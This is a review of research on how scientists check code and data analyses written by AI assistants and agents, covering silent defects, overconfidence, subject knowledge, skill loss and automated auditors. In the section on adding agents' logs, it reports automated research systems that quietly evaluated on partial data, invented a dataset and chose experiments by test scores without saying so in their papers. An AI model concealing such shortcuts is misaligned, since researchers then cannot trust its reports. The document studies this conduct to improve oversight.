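*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses a survey of researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. In the summer of 2025, 527 respondents each described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided the output was acceptable. Of these accounts, 506 had enough detail to classify, and many mentioned more than one check.

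| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Whether running the code is enough depends on the task. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a plot can see whether she got them. But a badly merged table can look normal, and in 26 of the 121 accounts of loading, cleaning or merging data, the researcher mentioned no check except running the code. One researcher made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on those. Another admitted that as the work on a piece of code got longer and more complicated, they read the code less and more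 often just ran it to see what happened.

The respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings had no clear relationship with which checks they reported, or how many, but they rose with confidence in the AI tool and with confidence in doing the task without it. This may mean that trust in the tool partly replaces checking, or that people who wrote "I ran it" had done more than run the code.

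Each account covers a single episode that the researcher remembered and chose to describe, so the table doesn't show how often scientists use each check. About 29% of the same respondents said they regularly use unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and about a third said they regularly use code review. Most were using a chatbot, and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool. Researchers who work with agents today may check differently, since an agent has usually run the code already.

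### Following 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check code written by an AI agent. The researchers gave 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

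In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

The researchers lost usable data for one silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. They traced how far the participant got in each:

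| Stage | Cases that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant did more than run the supplied checks | 65 | 6 |
| At least one check addressed the task's own requirements | 40 | 25 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| The participant repaired it | 26 | 4 |

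Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 cases (39%), including two of the 25 cases lost at the third stage. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tried a check aimed at what the task required. Participants who produced evidence of the defect usually repaired it, succeeding in 26 of 35 cases, compared with two of the other 36.

Participants were confident whether or not they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where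 they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

Halfway through, after three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they repaired 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. The share who did extra checks stayed at about 92%. The clearest change was that they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better targeted, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Average confidence hardly changed.

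More experienced programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The type of defect mattered even more:

| What the code did wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended | 1 of 12 |
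| Dropped people from a class list if they had attended another class | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first reading in the file instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept a person's first waiting-list request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Participants found it hardest to catch a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than". An agent in the eye-hospital study confused the same two signs. The two defects that kept the wrong record resemble Stata's forced removal of duplicates, which keeps whichever record comes first.

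### Reading tests and whole projects

Bridgeford and colleagues advise researchers to read an agent's tests as well as its code, but people also struggle to judge tests. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that raises an error unless the result has some stated property). The functions were correct, but language models had written the assertions, and half of those were wrong. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

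Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 10 of them are wrong. At these rates, a programmer would reject five of the wrong assertions and accept the other five. She would also reject about 23 correct ones, so she would spend most of her repair time on assertions that didn't need it.

Programmers who accepted wrong assertions took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected them took 123. Comments explaining the assertion in plain English did not improve accuracy. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. This is a reason to be cautious about agents' explanations of their own code, which usually read well even when they are incomplete.

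Experienced programmers did better in the coding-agent experiment, but Kaufman and colleagues found no sign of this in their study. The tasks differed, and the coding-agent result came from small groups, so it is unclear how much experience helps.

A scientist who audits a finished project has far more to read than one function. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) generated a paper from a research agent's work on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then inserted errors that misrepresented the code and logs. Four reviewers who had an hour with the paper and the code reported 21 problems in total, only one of which matched an inserted error. Some of the other 20 may have been genuine faults, and four people are too few for a reliable rate. The researchers were also comparing manual review with their own auditing tool. Still, an hour was not enough for these reviewers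 to compare the paper's claims with the code.

### How professional analysts check

The first detailed observations of people checking AI-written data analyses predate today's agents. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python. Most of the analyses contained a mistake. The analysts could see the code, a plain-English explanation, and the data before and after each step.

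In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began by working out what the AI had done. They often opened the data tables at this stage, but mainly to confirm that a step had worked as described. In 17 of the 31 cases where an analyst had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, the analyst switched to asking whether the data themselves made sense.

Analysts can catch mistakes by looking through the data or by noticing implausible results. When the AI listed the five best-rated Nivea products, it left out everything under the separate brand name "Nivea Men", which one analyst noticed while browsing the product table. Another analyst became suspicious because 2,800 flights a day seemed too many, and a third because *Jurassic World* was treated as a Bollywood film.

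Starting with the code works well if the mistake is visible there. But an analyst who finds nothing odd in the code for the clinic merge may never ask whether 120 rows make sense, unless she routinely checks the data too.

### Why people miss mistakes

The most common problem in the coding-agent experiment was that people checked the code without looking for any particular mistake. They ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases. Another did much better by noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the instructions said that capitalization should not matter. He tried an input that mixed them, and the code failed. Designing a test like this requires thinking about how the code could be wrong. Someone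 checking the clinic merge, for example, might ask what would happen if the same person appeared twice in the visits table.

Even experienced developers may treat a passed test as proof that code is correct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and some relied on test results as a guarantee that it was correct. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is often sensible, but a test can't rule out mistakes it doesn't check for.

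A second problem is that people come to trust a tool that usually works. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and *complacency* for the decline in attention when a system usually works. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said that he stopped thinking about the output once he knew that the AI was doing a good job. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that three of seven data scientists likewise relied on the tool unless its output looked wrong. People who work this way are likely to miss silent failures, which by definition look plausible.

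The experiment offers some evidence that this trust returns quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had one correct result in between. However, those 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful with the next task, but the experiment shows little sign of a lasting effect.

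In ordinary work, the run of successes would be much longer. Galiani and colleagues' agents succeeded on 97% of econometric tasks, or about 32 correct results for every wrong one. A researcher who finds no mistakes in the first 20 scripts has correctly learned that the agent is usually right, but she may have stopped reading closely by the time she reaches the faulty one.

This is a difficulty for Seto's plan to have an investigator approve each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on earlier research instead of a new experiment, but it identifies a weakness of checkpoints. A checkpoint can stop the analysis until the investigator clicks "approve", but it cannot make her read the code. A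 lab could instead require her to write down a specific check and its result, such as the number of rows before and after a merge. None of these studies tested that remedy, though it would at least leave a record of what she checked.

People can also misread evidence of a mistake. In five of the 35 cases in which participants produced output that exposed the defect, they did not realise what it meant. With the clinic data, a researcher might print the number of rows, see 120, and decide that it is right because she remembers that some patients came more than once. But 120 is the number of visits, and the script is supposed to compare patients.

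An AI's explanation can make such a misreading more likely. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the question was how many different products customers had bought in November and then returned. The AI counted the units returned instead. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the result because it matched. He had not confirmed that the result answered the original question. An analyst who writes down what she expects before reading the explanation is less likely to be misled this way.

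### From exercises to a scientist's own data

The experimental tasks resembled real analysis code. Most involved merging records, removing duplicates or adding up amounts, and data handling was also the most common use of AI in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. But checking a short exercise differs from checking one's own research in several ways. Some of these differences would make mistakes easier to notice in one's own research, and others would make them harder to notice.

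Scientists have some advantages over participants in a laboratory. They know their data and how it was collected, whereas participants know only what is in the instructions. Scientists also have more time and more at stake. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that he would have checked more carefully if they had mattered. During a project, scientists have several chances to notice a mistake, for instance when a later plot looks strange.

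In other ways, mistakes were easier to catch in the laboratory than in ordinary research. Each function was short and came with a written list of requirements, whereas a researcher who asks an agent to "find the effect of the programme" has no such list to compare the code with. Participants also knew that researchers were observing how they checked the work, and one in three tasks had a silent defect, a far higher rate than a good agent produces on routine work. Participants therefore probably expected to find mistakes and looked harder for them.

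The programmers in the coding-agent experiment were 19 to 35 years old, and few called themselves advanced. Some researchers who use agents program better than these participants, but others can hardly read code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that marketing and sales professionals could not reliably verify AI analyses of marketing data. None of these studies measured how often scientists catch naturally occurring mistakes in an agent's analysis of their own data, the rate that matters most for an audit.

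The 39% repair rate is therefore a poor forecast for any particular lab. The finding that people run general checks more readily than targeted ones is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the researchers in the survey described similar habits in their own work.

How much a reader reduces the risk also depends on which mistakes the agent makes. Suppose an agent fails silently in 3% of analyses. If a reader catches its mistakes as often as participants caught the ignored refunds, the rate of undetected failures falls to 0.75%. If the mistakes are mostly wrong inequality signs, and she catches them as rarely as participants did, it falls only to 2.75%. For these mistakes, she would do better to count the cases at the boundary, such as patients whose value equals the cutoff, than to reread the line.

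## Whether programming skill suffices without subject knowledge

A reader with programming skill can work out what a script does and catch every coding mistake, but still miss other faults. Judging whether the analysis is appropriate may require facts about the field, or about how researchers collected the data, that the code doesn't contain.

### One fault for a programmer, one for a specialist

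Suppose a city opened a new water treatment plant in 2015 and wants to know how much the lead in its tap water has fallen. It has 100 samples from before 2015 and 100 from later. An agent writes this script:

```
before = taps[taps.year < 2015].lead.mean()
after = taps.lead.mean()
print(before - after)
```

The script reports a fall of 4 micrograms per litre. A programmer who knows nothing about water can see that this is wrong, because the second line averages all 200 samples instead of the later 100. The early samples average 12 and the later ones 4, so the average of all of them is 8, and 12 − 8 = 4. She corrects the line:

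```
after = taps[taps.year >= 2015].lead.mean()
```

The script now reports a fall of 8. It does what its variable names suggest, and she has no reason to object to it.

A water chemist might suspect the way the samples were taken. Water that stands in the pipes overnight picks up lead, so the first water from a tap in the morning usually contains more lead than water drawn after the tap has run for a few minutes. If the city switched from morning samples to running water in 2015, the new sampling method could explain the whole fall of 8, and the plant may have had no effect. The table has columns for year and lead but none for how long the tap had run. In that case, the programmer's correction was right but moved the result further from the true effect, which was zero.

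The chemist could have asked about the sampling without reading any code. But if she couldn't read code, she would probably have missed the unfiltered average, because a fall of 4 is as believable as a fall of 8.

### Seto's Superfund study

In a case study from August 2026, Seto found that he needed both programming skill and subject knowledge. He wanted to know which sites on the National Priorities List contained certain nitrogen-bearing industrial chemicals. The list names the most contaminated sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The chemicals are related to a tyre additive that reacts with ozone to form a compound lethal to coho salmon in the streams of the Pacific Northwest.

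He downloaded the data from the Environmental Protection Agency and gave Claude Sonnet 5 access to the files. The agent then wrote R code to select the sites, look up the chemicals in a federal ranking of hazardous substances, draw maps, and group the sites by the mixtures found there. Four things went wrong:

| Fault | How Seto noticed | Knowledge that helped |
|---|---|---|
| The code kept only sites in four north-western states | He asked for the R script and checked it | R, and what he had wanted to ask |
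| The agent used its own broad definition of the chemicals | He had drawn up a list in advance | Chemistry and toxicology |
| The code for an interactive map used outdated settings | It stopped with an error | R |
| The cluster analysis counted some sites several times | The total did not match an earlier count | How the data file was organised |

At first the agent gave him only the number of sites. The problems with the states and the chemicals emerged when he asked for a script he could run himself. He had wanted results for the whole country as well as for the four states, but the code applied the regional limit to everything. With the right chemicals, this limit would have reduced 181 sites to nine.

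Defining the chemicals was harder. "Nitrogenous organic chemicals" could mean any organic compound that contains nitrogen, including caffeine. Seto meant 15 particular compounds that share industrial origins in dyes, rubber and other chemicals, and that can turn into substances that damage DNA or proteins. He replaced the phrase in the code with the compounds' unique registry numbers. A programmer could have seen which chemicals the agent had included without knowing which ones belonged there.

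Seto used the registry numbers to look up the 15 chemicals in the federal ranking, and the resulting table has 13 rows. The other two may not be in the ranking, which covers only about 275 substances. But the filter would also drop a chemical without warning if the ranking wrote its number differently. A programmer would know to ask which had happened, and someone would then have to search the ranking by name.

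The fault in the cluster analysis resembles the one in the clinic merge. The file had one row for each combination of site, chemical and contaminated medium, so a site with benzidine in both soil and groundwater had two rows. The agent grouped these rows as separate sites, then drew summary figures without detecting the problem. Seto noticed it because the total was not 181.

He then had the agent make a table with one row per site and a yes-or-no column for each chemical. The new analysis measured the difference between two sites by the Jaccard distance, which is the share of chemicals found at either site that are not found at both. If one site has benzidine and aniline and another has benzidine and carbazole, they share one chemical out of three, so the distance is 2/3. In the corrected results, 139 of the 181 sites fell into three clusters.

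The check against 181 worked because Seto had already corrected the earlier steps. If the list of chemicals had still been too broad, the first count would have been too high, and a correct cluster analysis would have matched that wrong count.

Seto reports that the agent's confident written summaries did not reveal the errors. But this is one researcher's account of one project, and nobody with only programming skill or only subject knowledge tried to audit the same code. His examples arguably do not show that every reviewer needs both. A programmer with a clear brief could have found the regional limit, repaired the map, and seen within minutes that site names repeated in the file. Only the choice of chemicals clearly required a specialist, and once Seto had written down the 15 numbers, anyone who could read R could check the script against them. So a specialist may be able to contribute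 much of her knowledge by writing it down before the audit starts.

### Specialists who cannot see the code

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu tested whether subject knowledge is enough for specialists who can't program to judge an analysis from a clear description of it. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals, and later another 18, none of whom had worked in programming or data science. A language model carried out eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. Participants saw a plain-language description of each analysis's methods and results, but not the code. The researchers had checked that each description matched what the code did.

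They also tried to make participants suspicious of the AI. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The top three performers received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten in the first survey missed some serious ones. Spotting several of the flaws required only knowledge of marketing. For example, the model ignored holidays and seasons when it explained why sales peaked on certain dates, and most participants did not object. They were better at criticising what the description contained than at noticing what it left out. When the model added new variables to help predict sales, none of the first ten participants named one that it should have added but hadn't.

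Other flaws could be noticed without special knowledge. In one task, the model had to estimate how sales would change if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In the second survey, Virk and Liu divided the description into separate steps, and eight of nine participants noticed. When Virk and Liu also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting. But on four other tasks, participants found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives. With nine people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

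About 72% of the flaws participants identified had some data-science content, but some of their criticisms were wrong. One manager thought the model should have used more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

These results suggest that a specialist cannot safely rely on a written explanation, but they do not show that she needs to read code. Participants could not explore the data, and some complained that they had no figures or charts to judge by. By contrast, the wildfire index team plotted its data at every stage, and Seto found his clustering fault by comparing two totals. The marketing professionals were also judging an unfamiliar company, and a specialist might notice more in her own data. The study had no comparison group of programmers, who would have seen at once that the code tested a single price but might have forgotten about the holidays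 too.

### Expertise and success in Claude Code sessions

The best large-scale evidence that subject knowledge matters comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report on expertise, which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

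The company had a language model read each transcript and rate the user from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the user gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The company did not ask users about their expertise or test their work. The rating applied only to the task at hand, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to follow. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner.

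The model also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the user's explicit confirmation. Most sessions lacked such evidence, which is why even experts had a verified success rate of only about a third. The rates of at least partial success, a looser standard, were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the rest.

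None of this evidence shows that an analysis is correct. If Claude Code makes the faulty clinic merge, and the researcher replies that the result is just what she needed and saves the script, the session could count as a verified success even though the result is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not observe what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code.

The way the model rated sessions may also have exaggerated the benefit of expertise. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, her session looks more successful, whether or not the tests check anything useful. But the ratings may also hide some of the benefit, because a session looks less successful when a specialist notices a wrong result and objects than when a novice accepts the same result with thanks.

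The bigger problem for an audit is that "expertise" here doesn't separate subject knowledge from programming knowledge. The report's example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of a particular codebase, so a software engineer who knows her own program well could count as an expert. The gap between 15% and 28% or more therefore partly reflects technical knowledge. The comparison by occupation addresses the question more directly. It suggests that people who aren't programmers can get agents to finish coding tasks, but it doesn't measure whether they notice when the finished code is wrong.

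### When the specialist misses the mistake

A scientist can know both programming and the subject and still miss a serious fault. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts the experience of the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, who had written about it himself in Nautilus magazine. With a lot of help from AI, Sutter wrote a new version of his algorithm for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. The new version ran ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger.

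In February 2026 Sutter presented the new version to a room of collaborators. About ten minutes in, one of them said that something seemed off. The code was handling the edges of the surveys incorrectly, which made everything that depended on that step wrong too. A survey covers only part of the sky and records no galaxies beyond its boundary, so carelessly written code could treat missing data as empty space. Sutter called the fault subtle and did not attribute it to a typo or a stray factor of two.

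Sutter knew the field and the original algorithm, so the case suggests that subject knowledge does not always protect a researcher from such mistakes. It also suggests that judging a result by its plausibility can still help. The collaborator, a second specialist who had not spent weeks on the project, raised the objection during a talk, presumably in response to what Sutter said or showed and not after a close reading of the code.

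But one anecdote can't establish how often this happens, and we hear such stories only when somebody notices the fault. A programmer from outside astronomy might have found this one by testing the code on a simulated survey with known voids near its edge, if she had thought of the edge. Astronomers could also make the same mistake in code they wrote by hand.

Specialists are also useful for dismissing false alarms. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to search astrophysics papers and listed 872 major errors. Durrett is a computer scientist, so he relied on Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to check claims about papers Torrey knew. The first alleged error was a statement that some galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's proposed correction relied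 too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey checked only a few claims, and they concerned papers rather than code. Still, a code auditor from outside the field may likewise report a standard practice as a mistake, and the researchers then have to spend time explaining it.

### The comparison nobody has made

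None of these studies gave the same scientific code to both programmers and subject specialists. In the experiment with 71 silent defects, experienced programmers repaired more of them, but the instructions supplied all the subject knowledge participants needed. The marketing study tested people with subject knowledge but hid the code from them.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take real analysis scripts and add faults of both kinds, such as an average over the wrong rows and a comparison across a change in sampling method. They could then give the scripts and data to programmers from outside the field, to specialists who can't program, and to people who can do both, and count the faults and false alarms each group reports. Including pairs of one programmer and one specialist would be useful, because many labs could arrange such a pair more easily than find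 one person with both skills. The researchers could also give half the programmers a detailed description of how the data were collected. If those programmers did nearly as well as the specialists, a lab could improve its audits by writing better documentation.

### Whether people who rely on AI learn to read code

A lab that wants people with both programming skill and subject knowledge has to train them in both. Many scientists learned to read analysis code by writing it, but agents now do much of that writing. Usage data such as Anthropic's can't show how this affects learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data record people using skills they already have, not whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

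Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, who had to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

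The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Auditing requires both skills. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the gap varied because both groups read code during the tasks, but the people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

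| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
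| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The trial lasted about an hour and involved a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because agents require even less of the user.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with an actual agent, supports the same conclusion. In it, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among the agent's users, skilled and unskilled programmers produced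 equally accurate websites, but the skilled ones understood the code better. This helps interpret Anthropic's figures, because people who finish coding tasks about equally often may still differ widely in how well they could audit the result.

Many of those questions tested memory, but an auditor has the code in front of her. The same caveat applies to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), in which 55 first-year students solved short programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems, compared with 69% for the web search group, but remembered less about them two days later (39% compared with 52%).

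*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the closest test to an audit. Its 35 participants wrote one short program themselves and produced another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted small faults in both, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more faults in their own code and worked 20% faster. The difference is modest, but each program was a single function. Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

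*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), however, found that beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did about as well without it as those who had never had one, both immediately after training and a week later. These beginners also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have given them the practice that people miss when they hand over the whole task. None of these experiments followed scientists over the months or years in which they learn to analyse data, or measured whether experienced programmers lose existing skills.

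Seto suggests that junior researchers could practise by reviewing an agent's output under a senior colleague's supervision. The trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests that this practice should include finding and fixing errors without AI help. For example, a supervisor could give a student an old script containing the clinic merge, along with both tables, and ask her why the result is wrong.

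## Whether software can do the auditing

Training people to audit code takes time, and a lab may have nobody free to do it. Several groups have therefore built software to audit analyses that AI agents write. Some of these tools read only the finished code. Others also read the record of the agent's session, or check each step while the agent is working. Most rely on language models, so they can miss mistakes and report ones that don't exist.

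### Reading the code without running it

Before AI coding tools became available, about 15 people in the World Bank's Development Impact department reviewed each other's code every quarter using standard checklists. They reported learning something new even in repeat rounds, but finding the time was difficult. Singh and colleagues have now combined the checklists with lessons from the bank's reproducibility reviews to make a *skill*, a set of instructions and reference material that an AI agent follows whenever a researcher wants a review. The skill has the agent work through the same list of more than 60 checks each time, whereas an agent told only to "review my code" may look for different problems from one review to the next.

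The researcher first confirms that the folder contains no confidential data. The agent then reads the code and documentation without opening the data, running any scripts or changing any files. Its report gives the location of each problem and a recommended next step. It rates each problem as critical, high, medium or low by how much the problem could affect the research, not by how hard it is to fix.

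The report also sorts the problems by who can fix them. The agent can fix mechanical faults by itself, but for some other problems it first needs a fact or a decision from the researcher. The researcher makes the analytical judgements, such as who belongs in the sample or which model to use. The agent changes nothing until she has chosen which problems it should fix. She can review and undo its changes with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files.

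Singh and colleagues tested the tool on one small package of made-up code with three of the mistakes described earlier: a `merge m:m`, a forced removal of duplicates, and standard errors that did not match the comment above them. The tool rated all three as high and also found a file path that would work on only one computer. The test cannot show how many mistakes the tool would miss in a real project, because it included only three, all of a kind that the tool's designers had in mind. It also did not measure false alarms.

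Keeping the agent away from the data protects confidentiality, but the researcher must then open the data herself to check whether a suspicious merge did any harm.

### Adding the agent's logs

Even a careful reader of the final code can't see some mistakes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two systems that automate machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. In one run, a system tested its method on only part of the data it had received, and in another, it made up a new dataset to save time. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this.

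The systems also run many experiments and choose which to report. To see how they choose, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test result. One system, The AI Scientist v2, chose that experiment in 49% of trials after the reversal, having never chosen it before. Using test data to select an experiment is a form of data leakage, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiment cannot know about the other four.

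Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They gave the auditor rules for detecting that fault, along with either a project's paper alone or the paper, the code and the logs of every experiment.

| Fault | Found from the paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
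|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of sound projects that the auditor wrongly flagged. With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance, and it flagged sound projects for leakage more often than it flagged faulty ones. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

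Even the better results would cause trouble in practice, because faults are probably less common in real projects than in this test. Suppose a journal receives 100 projects and 10 of them have a particular fault. At the overall rates, the auditor would flag about eight of the 10 projects with the fault and 27 of the 90 without it, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

Newer models would probably do better than one from 2025. Leakage and misused measures were so rare in the original projects that Luo and colleagues added them by hand and changed the logs to match. The test may therefore have been easier or harder than a real audit. Auditing from logs also requires the logs to be complete.

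Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026). Only three of the nine agents produced any submission that passed the integrity review. The work highlights the limits of checking only the final manuscript, according to the article.

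### Describing what the code does

A researcher who cannot easily read a long script might still recognise a mistake in a description of it. The physicists Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, have a separate agent write such a description. Their system works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a task card that lists the selection rules, plots and outputs she wants.
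2. One agent picks suitable ready-made functions, another writes the code, and others repair or rewrite it if it crashes.
3. An agent called the tracer takes each item on the card, finds the code that carries it out, and follows the variables back to their source.
4. An agent called the critique compares this description with the card and lists possible mismatches and hidden assumptions for a person to judge.

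For example, one card requires photons above a certain momentum. The tracer quotes the filter that selects them, names the photon collection it applies to, and gives the line numbers. These details make its description easier to check than an ordinary summary.

Hammad and Nojiri ran five particle-collision analyses ten times each with Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a lab to run on its own computers. Most runs took about a minute and a half, including the review. All 50 scripts ran on the first attempt, but in two of the five analyses every script contained at least one mistake. The table shows what happened to four mistakes, one of them from a later version of a card. Jets are sprays of particles, and muons are particles similar to electrons but heavier.

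| What the code did wrong | Scripts affected | Visible in the tracer's description | Reported by the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured an angle between the wrong objects | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Used the wrong angular limit for muons | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Used the jet with the most momentum instead of the nearest one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Discarded collisions outside a range meant only for a plot | 9 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

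The mistake about the nearest jet was visible in the description all eight times, but it appeared in the critique only once. A researcher would have done better to read the description herself than to rely on the critique's list, at least for the quantities that mattered most to her.

The last mistake is more worrying because nine of the ten scripts made it, so someone comparing the results would probably have concluded that the tenth script was faulty. The card asked for a plot of the top quark's mass between 100 and 250 GeV, a unit physicists use for mass. The nine scripts treated this range as a filter and threw away every collision outside it, which left 1,205 collisions, while the tenth kept 1,777.

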